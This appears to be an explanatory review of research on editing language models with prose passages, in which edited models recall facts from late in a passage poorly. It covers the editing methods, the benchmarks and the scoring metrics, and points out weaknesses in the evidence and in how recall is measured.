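# Context reliance after knowledge editing: why models edited with a passage fail to recall its facts on their own

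## Background: editing a model with a passage

Knowledge editing means changing a trained language model so that it learns a particular new fact while the rest of its knowledge stays the same. Early methods handled one short fact at a time. Since about 2024, researchers have also tried to edit models with whole passages of prose, which usually state several facts. The edited model can often recite the passage but cannot answer a question about one fact in it, and it fails more often the later the fact appears. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, named this problem context reliance, because the model can recall the fact when the question follows the text that came before the fact in the passage.

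### How a model predicts text

A language model takes text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a current model has a vocabulary of a hundred thousand tokens or more. To generate text, a program picks one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*).

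The weights are the numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two open models used in most of the experiments on this problem, have roughly eight and seven billion weights, arranged in a stack of about thirty layers. At each layer, every token of the input has a hidden state, which is a list of a few thousand numbers. The layer adds to it the output of an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward module (often called an "MLP"), which works on each position separately. A token's hidden state can reflect earlier text but not later text.

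Training sets a model's weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The weights stop changing when training ends, so the facts the model learned start to go out of date. *AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Olympics when the answer has become Paris. Retraining the model for every such update takes far too much computation. Ordinary fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new material, takes less but can overfit to that material and damage other knowledge. Researchers are therefore interested in small, targeted changes to the weights that leave unrelated answers the same, a property they call locality.

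The obvious alternative to editing is to leave the weights alone and paste the new text into the prompt. In *Everything is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a Llama2-7B model on questions about single facts. It scored about 94 out of 100 with the text in the prompt, against 42 with their own editor. They call the comparison a kind of cheating, since the prompt leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged and the user has to supply the text every time. Still, the result shows that the same model can use these facts when it reads them.

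### From one fact to a passage

Older editing methods start from a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Olympics, were held in, Paris). The target is a word or two, and the subject marks a definite place in the input for the editor to work on. News rarely comes as triples. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the announcement of a company takeover may name the new parent company, the incoming chief executive and the new reporting lines together, without indicating which fact a user will ask about.

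Zhou and colleagues print a typical passage from the AKEW benchmark, four sentences about Marek Edelman. The first introduces him as a Polish-Jewish activist who spent much of his life working in London. In the second, he takes part in the Warsaw Ghetto Uprising and moves to London to continue his human-rights work. The third adds that he was also a cardiologist, and the fourth vaguely praises his legacy. The London detail is made up, as the real Edelman stayed in Poland after the war. Written as a triple, the whole edit would be (Marek Edelman, worked in, London).

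The passage about Edelman is an editing passage, the free-form text on which the model is edited. It contains several atomic facts that someone could ask about separately: what Edelman was, where he worked, which uprising he joined, and what he did in medicine. The third sentence begins with "He", so someone who read it outside the passage would not know whose profession it describes.

### The passage loss and teacher forcing

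The plainest way to edit with a passage is to go on doing what training did in the first place. Write the passage as tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and the weights as $\theta$. The quantity to minimise, the passage loss, is

$$
L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t;\, \theta).
$$

The loss is the average, over all tokens in the passage, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives each token based on the tokens before it. A token with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6, so unlikely tokens dominate the loss at the start of training. The loss does not distinguish tokens that carry a fact from tokens that make the sentence grammatical.

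For example, a passage might contain the words "He also worked as a cardiologist". If each word is one token, the model predicts "cardiologist" from the passage up to and including "as a". The unedited model might give "cardiologist" a probability of 2 per cent and "journalist" 30 per cent. When generating text freely, it might well choose "journalist" and continue from there. In training, the loss at this step depends only on the probability of "cardiologist", which gradient descent increases. The input for the following token then contains "cardiologist", regardless of the model's prediction. Training a model to predict each token from the correct earlier text, rather than from its own output, is called teacher forcing.

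Teacher forcing makes training fast and stable, but it also means that in every training step on this passage, the word "cardiologist" comes after the same two and a half sentences about activism, London and the uprising. A user who asks what Edelman did in medicine doesn't supply this preceding context.

Zhou and colleagues stop an edit when the training loss falls below 0.01, or after 25 steps. At an average loss of 0.01, the model typically gives each token of the passage a probability of 99 per cent, and the probability of reproducing a hundred-token passage word for word is about 37 per cent. An edit that reaches the threshold has therefore come close to memorising the passage, so a high training loss doesn't explain failures to recall its facts.

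### Two families of editor

A direct-optimisation editor updates chosen weights by gradient descent on the text itself. The simplest is FT (fine-tuning), which Zhou and colleagues apply to the feed-forward module of layer 21 only, because that layer worked best in their trials. LoRA, a widely used method for fine-tuning with few trainable parameters, freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, and trains only those two. At the rank of 8 used in these experiments, LoRA trains about 147,000 numbers for a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, which contains 59 million. A variant, AdaLoRA, gives a higher rank to the matrices where it seems most useful.

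Fine-tuning had a poor reputation among editing researchers. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, attributed much of this to a poorly configured baseline. Most papers compared against FT-L, which computes its loss only on the final prediction token, whereas FT-M computes it on every token of the target. When they fine-tuned one layer of Llama3-8B and kept everything else equal, switching from FT-L to FT-M raised an overall semantic similarity score from 38 to 85 out of 100. Their optimised recipe, FT-UKE, then beat specialised editing methods on most measures.

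They also recommend wrapping the edit in the model's chat template, the fixed markers that set off a user's turn. With AdaLoRA, the template raised the same score from 71 to 87. Their comparison for single-layer fine-tuning is less useful because all eight figures in its "without template" row match the row printed elsewhere for a different editor on a different model, which looks like a copying error.

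A locate-then-edit editor first finds a hidden state that would make the model produce the new text, then changes the weights so that the model reaches that state on its own. This approach comes from ROME and MEMIT, two methods by Kevin Meng and colleagues for editing triples. Both pick a token in the prompt, usually the last token of the subject's name, and find influential layers by perturbing the input and checking which internal states affect the answer. They then use gradient descent to find a shift $\delta$ that makes the new object likely when added to the hidden state at that token. Finally, they use least squares to change the feed-forward weights so that the model produces this shift itself.

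AlphaEdit is another method of this kind and also takes triples. Before applying a weight change, it uses a projection to remove any component that would affect the module's response to a large sample of existing knowledge. To use it on passages, Zhou and colleagues made a variant, AlphaEdit-D, which edits a list of triples drawn from the passage. They assumed perfect extraction and turned the test questions themselves into the triples, which favored AlphaEdit-D.

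UnKE, by Deng and colleagues, was the first editor in this family built for passages. It works at layer 7 on the last token of a question about the passage, rather than on a subject, because free text may not have one. Gradient descent finds a shift in that token's state that makes the model answer with the entire passage. UnKE then retrains all of layer 7, including attention, to produce the shifted state for that question, while penalties limit changes to the states at the question's other tokens and in a sample of ordinary text. Without the penalty on the question's other tokens, the similarity score on the editing question fell from 99.6 to 21.2.

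Jiang and colleagues argue that the single hidden state edited in this scheme cannot encode a long text. In their tests, the scores of MEMIT and AlphaEdit dropped sharply once the target passed about 30 tokens. AnyEdit therefore cuts the passage into chunks, usually of 40 or 50 tokens, and finds a separate shift to the hidden state at the token just before each chunk. Each shift maximises the probability of its chunk given the question and the correct text of all earlier chunks, so AnyEdit also uses teacher forcing. *AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps this scheme but cuts the passage where its meaning changes instead of at fixed lengths, detecting the changes with a measure called Bayesian surprise.

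AnyEdit trains the first shift only on the first chunk, although that shift also changes the states from which the model computes everything later. *μKE* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains each shift on all the text that follows it. For a passage of three chunks, the first shift is trained to raise the probability of chunk one, of chunks one and two together, and of all three. The second shift is trained in the same nested way on chunks two and three, which is why the method's full name is Matryoshka Unstructured Knowledge Editing. Early chunks count for more because they appear in more terms of the training objective. In the paper's experiments, optimising the shifts in turn worked better than the simpler approach of optimising them all together on the whole passage.

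Later results depend on what text each editor trains on, and here the division does not follow the two families.

| Editor | Family | Trains on | Weights it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT, as run by Zhou and colleagues | Direct optimisation | Raw passage alone | Feed-forward module of one layer |
| LoRA and AdaLoRA, as run by Zhou and colleagues | Direct optimisation | Raw passage alone | Small added matrices in every layer |
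| FT-M and FT-UKE, as run by Xiong and colleagues | Direct optimisation | Editing question, then passage | One feed-forward matrix in one layer |
| AlphaEdit | Locate-then-edit | Triples | Feed-forward weights in a few layers |
| UnKE | Locate-then-edit | Editing question, then passage | All of layer 7 |
| AnyEdit and μKE | Locate-then-edit | Editing question, then passage in chunks | Those of the method they extend, MEMIT or UnKE |

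FT on the raw passage raises the probability of "cardiologist" after the sentences that precede it. FT-M raises it after the editing question plus those sentences, so a user's question differs from the training input in two respects instead of one. The set-up can't be identified from the method's name alone. For instance, Xiong and colleagues ran AdaLoRA with a question, and Liu and colleagues pair each passage with a deliberately vague instruction of the form "introduce X", reasoning that people who request an edit seldom list the facts that have changed.

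### What the benchmarks contain

UnKEBench, which Deng and colleagues built alongside UnKE, has 1,000 entries. One concerns Maurice Le Boucher, an organist with over 20 years' experience who plays every Sunday at St. Mary's Church. The entry consists of the passage, a broad question that the passage answers, a paraphrase of that question, and several sub-questions on single facts, such as how long Le Boucher has played. ChatGPT wrote the questions, and these were checked automatically and by hand. The answers to the sub-questions are at most 15 tokens long. The passages are deliberately false, so if the model answers correctly after the edit, the answer should have come from the edit and not from its original training.

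An entry therefore supports two tests. Passage recall is how well the edited model reproduces the passage when given the editing question, and atomic-fact recall is how well it answers the sub-questions. Most of the published success of UnKE, AnyEdit, μKE and FT-UKE is in passage recall, tested with the editing question or a paraphrase of it.

MQuAKE tests the harder task of combining facts. Each entry has a set of edited triples and questions that take two to four steps to answer. In one entry, the edits make Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom and Emmerson Mnangagwa its head of state, and the question is who is head of state of the country where Santos holds citizenship. Zhou and colleagues use the 3,000 entries of the counterfactual part. The original dataset has no passages, so Liu and colleagues expanded each statement into a passage.

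AKEW, the source of the Edelman passage, draws on MQuAKE, on CounterFact, an older set of false triples, and on real changes recorded in Wikidata. It presents each update as a triple, as a passage, and as triples extracted automatically from the passage. Most of the work on context reliance uses the CounterFact part, which has 975 entries. Each entry has a passage, one question about the changed fact, and unfinished statements for the model to complete, such as one about Edelman being known for his involvement in an uprising.

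AKEW did not come with ordinary questions about single facts, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *FABLE*. Both that team and Zhou and colleagues therefore had language models write some. AKEW's statements do follow the order of the passage, so recall can be plotted directly against position. UnKEBench's sub-questions come in no fixed order, so Zhou and colleagues had a language model sort them. They attribute the smoother curves on that benchmark to the model's sorting mistakes.

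## Later facts are recalled worse, and restoring the passage brings them back

Language models pick up most of their knowledge by next-token prediction, so Zhou and colleagues asked whether the same training would work for editing. They edited the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with FT, LoRA and AdaLoRA. With each method, they trained the model on an AKEW passage exactly as written, then asked it about individual facts from the passage.

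The tests followed the order of the passage and used both AKEW's unfinished statements and the same statements rewritten as ordinary questions. Those about Marek Edelman cover what he was, then where he worked, then which uprising he joined. Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores at each position, grouping all positions after the sixth together.

### The decline from early facts to late ones

The later a fact appeared in the passage, the worse the edited models recalled it. Between the first position and the last group, scores fell by up to 38.3 per cent on BERT score, which compares meaning, and by up to 56.0 per cent on ROUGE, which compares wording. In a separate comparison, scores with FT fell by 30.5 per cent on BERT score and 41.8 per cent on ROUGE. The paper doesn't specify whether these declines are in percentage points or percentages of the starting score. Recall declined with all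 three editors, both model families and both question formats, and training for more steps did not remove the decline.

Recall falls less steeply on UnKEBench, where a language model sorted the questions by where their facts appear in the passage. Any sorting mistakes would have put some early facts in late groups and some late facts in early ones, bringing the group averages closer together. Such mistakes are therefore more likely to have hidden part of a decline than to have created one.

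Recall of later facts also declines more steeply in larger models, at least within one family. Zhou and colleagues ran FT on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found a decline at every size. The trend with size is hard to interpret. If a larger model recalls the early facts better, its recall has more room to drop. The relative depth of the edit may also have varied. According to the paper, FT edits layer 21, which would be near the top of the 24-layer 0.5B model but below the middle of the 48-layer 14B model if the researchers used the same layer throughout.

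### The same decline with other editors

These curves cover only editors that optimise the weights directly on the passage. The locate-then-edit methods, UnKE and AnyEdit, barely improved recall, so it had little room to fall for later facts. On AKEW's unfinished statements, the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B had an average ROUGE score of 17.6 before editing, 19.2 after UnKE and 19.7 after AnyEdit, compared with 51.8 after FT. Zhou and colleagues suspect that UnKE and AnyEdit tie the new facts to the question used for editing, so the model fails to recall them when asked other questions.

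In October 2026, Wu, Zhang and colleagues reported the same decline for a wider set of editors in *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, which shares no authors with the earlier paper. They tested LoRA, FT-M, the locate-then-edit methods μKE and UnKE, and COIN\*, a simplified version of Zhou and colleagues' remedy. They edited instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on UnFine, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues that extends UnKEBench and the CounterFact and MQuAKE parts of AKEW. Here the editors trained the models on the editing question as well as the passage. At test time the models saw only a question about one fact and an instruction to answer within 20 words.

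The table gives the percentage of words in the reference answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. Each cell shows the score on the first question, then the fifth.

| Editor | Qwen2.5, UnKEBench | Qwen2.5, CounterFact | Qwen2.5, MQuAKE | Llama3.1, UnKEBench | Llama3.1, CounterFact | Llama3.1, MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 59.3 → 38.4 | 79.3 → 54.5 | 71.2 → 59.6 | 70.6 → 42.9 | 86.7 → 65.6 | 78.9 → 65.7 |
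| COIN\* | 65.9 → 36.5 | 81.3 → 50.0 | 73.3 → 56.3 | 66.6 → 42.1 | 81.2 → 58.9 | 72.9 → 57.2 |
| FT-M | 33.8 → 25.6 | 59.9 → 35.3 | 55.2 → 41.8 | 65.1 → 40.5 | 82.0 → 57.1 | 72.3 → 58.0 |
| μKE | 37.2 → 29.1 | 50.5 → 39.1 | 45.2 → 42.7 | 43.6 → 31.0 | 62.6 → 46.2 | 57.0 → 44.7 |
| UnKE | 36.4 → 29.8 | 49.0 → 38.0 | 45.8 → 43.0 | 40.8 → 28.3 | 54.6 → 43.0 | 53.3 → 45.5 |

The fifth question scores lower than the first in all 30 cells. On average, the score falls by about 20 points (29 per cent of the starting score) for the three direct-optimisation editors and by about 10 points (20 per cent) for μKE and UnKE, which start some 22 points lower. COIN\* also declines, although its training objective is meant to prevent this decline.

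After FT-M on the UnKEBench part, Qwen2.5 scored 99.9 on reproducing the passage but 23.2 on its individual facts, both measured by ROUGE recall. Failure to learn the passage therefore can't explain the low scores on individual facts.

For the locate-then-edit methods on Qwen2.5, the evidence that later facts are recalled worse is weaker than the table suggests. UnKE scores 49.0, 38.0, 38.4, 42.4 and 38.0 on the five CounterFact questions, so the whole fall comes between the first question and the second. On the MQuAKE part, μKE rises from 45.2 to 48.9 before it falls. Some UnKEBench passages have a sixth and a seventh question, on which LoRA on Qwen2.5 drops as low as 24.2 while μKE climbs back from 25.1 to 35.6. Those last scores seem to be based on very few answers, since every hit rate (the share of key phrases recovered) that Wu and colleagues report for the seventh question is a multiple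 of 1/26.

Question number is also only a rough guide to where a fact appears in the passage. For the two AKEW parts, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write five questions per passage. They asked for varied angles and little overlap between answers, but not for questions in passage order. Random shuffling would make the measured decline smaller, as would sorting mistakes on UnKEBench. The order could also be biased, because the model may begin with the most obvious fact.

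Late facts may be harder to recall for reasons other than their position. In the UnKEBench passage about the organist Maurice Le Boucher, the answer to the first question is "Over 20 years", while the answer to the last is a full phrase about his dedication to his craft and his ability to captivate audiences. Even if a model had learned both equally well, the second answer would be harder to match. Editing on passages with reordered sentences would separate the effect of position from that of content, but neither study reports recall after such an edit.

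### The recovery test

Zhou and colleagues attributed the decline to missing context. In training, the model always sees the text before a fact, but a user's question does not include that text. Later facts have more text before them, so more is missing from the question, which would explain why their recall is worse.

Context reliance means that the edited model recalls a fact when its preceding context is present and fails when that context is absent. The positional decline by itself cannot establish this, because every test question in those curves comes without the context. The recovery test compares the two conditions directly. For the fact that Edelman was a cardiologist, it would go as follows:

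1. Edit the model on the whole passage.
2. Ask what Edelman did in medicine, with no other text, and record the probability of the right answer.
3. Take the part of the passage that comes before this fact, about his activism, London and the uprising, and check that the right answer does not appear in it.
4. Put that text in front of the same question and record the probability again.

The check in the third step is needed because a model can copy an answer from its prompt. In the Edelman passage, a question about where he moved after the uprising would fail the check, since the first sentence mentions London. Measuring the probability of the right answer, not just whether the model produces it, also makes the test more sensitive. It can detect a rise from 1 per cent to 20 per cent even if another answer is still more likely.

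The probability of the right answer fell sharply for later facts without the context, but almost recovered when the context was restored. The gap between the two conditions should be small for the first fact, which has little or nothing before it, and larger for later facts. The reported gap does grow with position.

This result largely addresses the concern that late questions are just harder, because the question is the same in both conditions and an inherently hard question should stay hard when the earlier text is restored. The check rules out copying, but the model could still have guessed from related text, so the test doesn't show how well it had learned the fact. Wu and colleagues replicated the decline but did not repeat this test.

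### What the edited models write

Zhou and colleagues print several answers from the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B, including a set about an UnKEBench passage on the biologist Kalevi Kull. The passage's first sentence says that he was born in Florentia on May 16, 1952. The second cites a birth certificate from the Florentia City Hall and names his parents as Mart and Liisa Kull. The third says that he spent his early childhood in the city.

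After editing with FT, the model correctly gives Kull's birthplace. When asked for his birth date, it begins "According to his birth certificate, which was obtained from the Florentia City Hall", then returns to the birth certificate without giving a date. It names his parents correctly and stops. When asked where Kull spent his early childhood, it repeats the clause about the certificate instead of answering.

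With LoRA, the model does worse, and opens three of its four answers with the birth certificate. In two of them it then says that Kull was born in Florentia, which answers the question about his birthplace but not the one about his early childhood. It answers the question about his parents correctly, but then mentions the certificate and continues with the next sentence of the passage. After COIN, the full version of the remedy, the model answers all four questions briefly and correctly.

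Zhou and colleagues attribute the recitation to reliance on preceding context, and suggest that the model generates the extra text to work towards the answer. The example fits this explanation only loosely. Kull's date of birth is in the first sentence of the passage, before the clause about the certificate, so that clause cannot be the context in which the model learned the date. The parents' names directly follow the clause, yet FT produces them without any recitation. A simpler explanation is that a question about Kull's birth prompts the model to recite a nearby part of the passage.

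Liu and colleagues found something similar with their own version of COIN. They asked an edited model which artists the songwriter Elvin Penner had written hits for. The passage names Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran. The model introduced Penner as a well-known songwriter and then repeated the whole passage, so the answer appeared only as part of the recitation.

Other failures involve no recitation. In examples from Wu and colleagues, a model edited with FT-M gives Charles Alfred Pillsbury's birth year as 1850, but the passage gives 1842. Another, edited with COIN\*, gives Henry Feilden's age on joining the local council as 35 instead of 25. When asked how many people Herlyn Espinal employs, a model edited with LoRA answers that Espinal is a politician and employs no one, although the passage gives the number as over 50. These answers are fluent and brief, and a user would have no reason to doubt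 them.

Some of these failures may be partly due to ambiguous questions. One AKEW passage is about the French actress Blanchette Brunoy. Given a statement that starts "Brunoy gained recognition for", the model edited with AnyEdit continues with "its historic clock tower". Models edited with FT and LoRA also write "its". Brunoy is also a town near Paris, and the surname alone doesn't indicate which one the statement is about. The start of the passage would make that clear, so restoring it could help with a statement like this even if the edit had not tied the fact to its context.

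### Splitting and paraphrasing the passage

Removing the text before each fact from training, an obvious fix if that text causes the problem, did not eliminate the overall decline in recall from earlier to later facts. Zhou and colleagues split each passage into sentences and trained on them separately. Recall of later facts improved slightly, but recall of the earliest facts dropped a good deal.

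The researchers think splitting the passage destroys the links between sentences, so the model can no longer tell what "he" or "it" refers to. On its own, the third sentence of the Edelman passage teaches the model only that some unnamed man was a cardiologist. This is a good explanation for why later facts stay hard to recall, since later sentences rely more on pronouns. It doesn't explain why splitting also hurts recall of facts from the start of the passage, because an opening sentence usually names its subject and has no sentence before it even in the unsplit passage. The paper gives no separate reason for that loss.

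The result also fits poorly with the context-reliance account. Training on separate sentences removes most of the preceding context, so if that context were the whole cause, the curve should have flattened much more than it did. Pronouns left without referents may have cancelled out the benefit. Replacing each pronoun with a name before splitting the passage would test this, but the paper doesn't do so.

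For the other fix, Zhou and colleagues paraphrased each passage several times, varying the syntax and style in the hope of stopping the model from memorising one fixed pattern. Recall got worse at every position, and the decline from earlier to later facts was no smaller.

They suggest that the paraphrases may have added noise that interfered with learning, which would explain the general drop. They also suggest that, because the versions share the same meaning, they may have strengthened the model's dependence on the surrounding content even though the wording changed. If the paraphrases keep the passage's order, Edelman's work as a cardiologist still comes after London and the uprising in every version, and the model is never trained to recall it from a question alone.

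## How recall is scored and what each score can hide

A model edited on a passage may answer a question with two names, a full sentence or the entire passage. All three can contain the right fact, so the scoring method affects whether the edit looks successful, though the choice of question affects this even more.

### Scores that match words

ROUGE-L starts from the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the reference answer is "North Island of New Zealand" and the model writes "North of Zealand", so the longest common subsequence has three words. Write LCS for its length, $l$ for the number of words in the model's output and $n$ for the number in the reference. Precision, recall and F1 are then

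$$
P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{l}, \qquad R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}}{l+n}.
$$

In the example, precision is 3/3, recall is 3/5, and F1, which lies between the two, is 0.75. Every unneeded word in the output lowers precision, but adding words can raise recall and never lowers it.

Wang and colleagues also report longest-common-subsequence coverage, which is LCS divided by $n$, the same formula as ROUGE-L recall. Their separate ROUGE-L figures for single facts are mostly 5 to 12 points lower than coverage, so they must be calculated differently. If a paper reports "ROUGE-L" without saying which of the three versions it used, readers can't tell how much a long answer lowered the score.

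Hit Rate checks only the words that carry the fact. Each reference answer comes with a list of $m$ key phrases, and the score is the share of them that appear in the output $o$:

$$
\mathrm{HR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}(kp_i \text{ is a substring of } o),
$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues describe Hit Rate in their main text as a check for all the key phrases, but the formula takes an average, so an answer with one phrase out of two gets half marks.

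Hit Rate uses exact matching, so a correct answer can score zero if its wording differs from the reference. Zhou and colleagues asked a model edited with COIN for Kalevi Kull's date of birth. It answered "On 16 May 1952", and the reference is "May 16, 1952". If the whole date is the key phrase, this answer has a Hit Rate of zero. Its coverage is two thirds, because the day and month are in a different order.

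### Scores that compare meaning

Embedding similarity should be more tolerant of rewording. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$
\mathrm{sim}(o,a) = \frac{e(o)\cdot e(a)}{\lVert e(o)\rVert\,\lVert e(a)\rVert},
$$

where $a$ is the reference answer. Papers on passage editing usually call this BERT score, a name that originally belonged to a metric that matches texts token by token. Both Zhou and colleagues and Wang and colleagues instead use a model named all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which produces one embedding for the whole text.

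Two texts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even if they disagree about the facts. Wang and colleagues asked an unedited Llama3-8B the editing questions from UnKEBench, whose passages contain invented facts the model had never seen. Its answers had an embedding similarity of 71.8 to those passages but a ROUGE-L of 22.7. Embedding similarity also rises little when a model learns to answer short questions. On AKEW's CounterFact passages, AnyEdit raised the same model's Hit Rate on single facts from 20.2 to 38.9, but its embedding similarity only from 26.4 to 30.4.

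Liu and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. For each question about a single fact, the judge reads the question, the expected fact and the edited model's answer, and returns 1 if the answer states or clearly entails the fact and 0 if not. Fact-level accuracy is the average of these verdicts:

$$
\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} j_i, \qquad j_i \in \{0,1\},
$$

where $m$ is now the number of questions. The prompt warns the judge that the expected fact may be false in the real world and tells it not to mark the answer down for that. A judge of this kind should accept a date in a different format. But the prompt has no rule against irrelevant text, so an answer that recites the whole passage also passes.

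Liu and colleagues use FActScore for questions about the whole passage. A language model breaks the response into atomic facts and checks each one against the passage. The score, which they call joint recall, is the share of those facts that the passage supports. But because the prompts break up the response rather than the passage, the score is closer to a measure of precision. A response that gives one correct fact and stops could get full marks, unless the scoring also penalises short responses.

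### Comparing answers to different questions

All these scores look at one answer at a time, so they can't show that a model gives the same answer to every question. Liu and colleagues therefore add a diversity score, which compares a model's answers $y_1, \dots, y_m$ to the $m$ questions about a passage:

$$
\mathrm{SelfBLEU} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{BLEU-4}\big(y_i;\{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big), \qquad \mathrm{Div} = 1 - \overline{\mathrm{SelfBLEU}}.
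$$

Here, BLEU-4 measures how many of the one- to four-word sequences in an answer also occur in the model's other answers. The bar means an average over all passages. If a model recites the same passage for all five questions, each BLEU-4 score is 1 and diversity is 0. Diversity is close to 1 (100 on the paper's scale) if the model answers each question directly, because the answers then share few four-word sequences.

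Wrong answers can be just as diverse as right ones. After 100 consecutive edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 got 0.2 per cent of single facts right but scored 97.0 on diversity. Liu and colleagues average passage-level accuracy, fact-level accuracy and diversity to give each editor an overall score. In this test AlphaEdit scores 33.0 and LoRA only 21.4, although LoRA recalled 16.1 per cent of the facts. A low diversity score is also ambiguous, because a model that refused every question in the same words would get one too.

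### Three answers to one question

Liu and colleagues print several answers to a question about which popular artists the songwriter Elvin Penner has written hit songs for. The reference answer, "Taylor Swift and Ed Sheeran", has five words. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, it would have two key phrases, one for each singer.

All the answers come from Llama-3.1-8B after different edits. With the paper's own method, the model replies in a 16-word sentence that repeats the question's wording and ends with both names. With AnyEdit, it recites the passage. The paper prints only 69 words of that passage, so the recitation's true precision is a little lower than the figure below. With UnKE, the model calls Penner a musician in Jamaica and names Sean Paul and Shaggy. The paper prints 18 words of that answer.

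The scores below are percentages and ignore punctuation. Embedding similarity is missing because computing it requires the embedding model.

| Score | Direct answer | Recitation | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L precision | 31 (5/16) | 7 (5/69) | 6 (1/18) |
| ROUGE-L recall, or coverage | 100 (5/5) | 100 (5/5) | 20 (1/5) |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 48 | 14 | 9 |
| Hit Rate | 100 (2/2) | 100 (2/2) | 0 (0/2) |
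| Judge, if it follows its prompt | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Diversity, if the model answers every question this way | High | 0 | High |

Coverage, Hit Rate and the judge's score don't distinguish the direct answer from the recitation. Precision is lower for the recitation, at 7 compared with 31 for the direct answer, and diversity falls to zero. The wrong answer gets 20 per cent coverage only because it contains the word "and". Another wrong answer in the paper, from the model edited with AlphaEdit, names Ariana Grande and Taylor Swift and would have a Hit Rate of 50.

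The same pattern appears in average scores. On Llama-3.1, COIN\*, the simplified version of COIN, scored 73.4 for fact-level accuracy and 17.4 for diversity. Liu and colleagues attribute the high accuracy largely to recitation.

Precision is hard to interpret without the other scores. The two names alone would score 100, but the direct answer about Penner scores less than a third of that because it puts them in a full sentence. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on UnKEBench passages, its answers averaged 71.8 on recall and 22.1 on precision. These averages suggest that the answers were about three times as long as the references, as is the direct answer about Penner. The model could have mostly answered in sentences, or it could have mixed brief answers with recitations.

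A limit on answer length can reverse the result for recitation. Cutting off the Penner recitation after 20 words would end it just before the first singer's name, and both Hit Rate and coverage would drop from 100 to 0. A fact from the first sentence would remain, so a model that always recites from the beginning would seem to recall early facts and forget late ones, even if it could produce all of them equally well. Liu and colleagues allow up to 200 tokens per answer on UnKEBench, which is enough for most of its passages.

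### Passage recall and atomic-fact recall

The choice of question can matter more than the choice of score. Deng and colleagues train UnKE to produce the passage in reply to one editing question, and the training objective includes no questions about single facts. Tests that use the editing question therefore measure what UnKE was trained to do.

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of question on the same edited models. The table shows ROUGE-L for reproducing the passage and Hit Rate for the single facts in it. Each cell lists the scores for the unedited model, UnKE and AnyEdit, in that order.

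| Model and source of passages | Passage, ROUGE-L | Single facts, Hit Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, UnKEBench | 22.7 / 93.4 / 90.3 | 5.0 / 20.6 / 23.7 |
| Llama3-8B, CounterFact | 15.5 / 97.0 / 95.0 | 20.2 / 32.6 / 38.9 |
| Llama3-8B, MQuAKE | 20.6 / 95.2 / 93.8 | 25.9 / 37.4 / 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UnKEBench | 23.7 / 90.2 / 92.0 | 3.9 / 12.9 / 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 18.8 / 89.8 / 90.8 | 16.8 / 21.2 / 32.3 |
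| Qwen2.5-7B, MQuAKE | 21.0 / 85.4 / 90.3 | 22.9 / 29.8 / 31.6 |

With Llama3-8B on UnKEBench, UnKE looks nearly perfect by the first measure but misses about four fifths of the key phrases by the second. The difference between the two scoring methods doesn't fully explain this gap, since ROUGE-L for the single facts was only 27.2.

One passage in the paper is about the composer Kathy Saltzman, whose work has been performed by the New York Philharmonic and the London Symphony Orchestra. After editing with UnKE, Llama3 and Qwen2.5 both reproduced this detail when reciting the passage. When asked which groups had performed Saltzman's work, Llama3 replied that Saltzman was a talented musician, and Qwen2.5 named the Los Angeles Philharmonic and the Boston Pops.

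Zhou and colleagues found even smaller gains. On UnKEBench's questions about single facts, the ROUGE-L F1 of Llama3-8B was 17.5 before editing, 17.1 after UnKE and 13.6 after AnyEdit. On ordinary questions about AKEW passages, it was 36.7, 34.4 and 35.3. They say their set-up can generally reproduce the published results for both editors, and attribute the difference to the questions. UnKE appears to raise Qwen2.5's F1 on AKEW's unfinished statements from 15.5 to 35.5, but this is probably a copying error. The reported precision and recall are both below 18, which makes an F1 of 35.5 impossible, and the same 35.5 appears in the column for ordinary questions.

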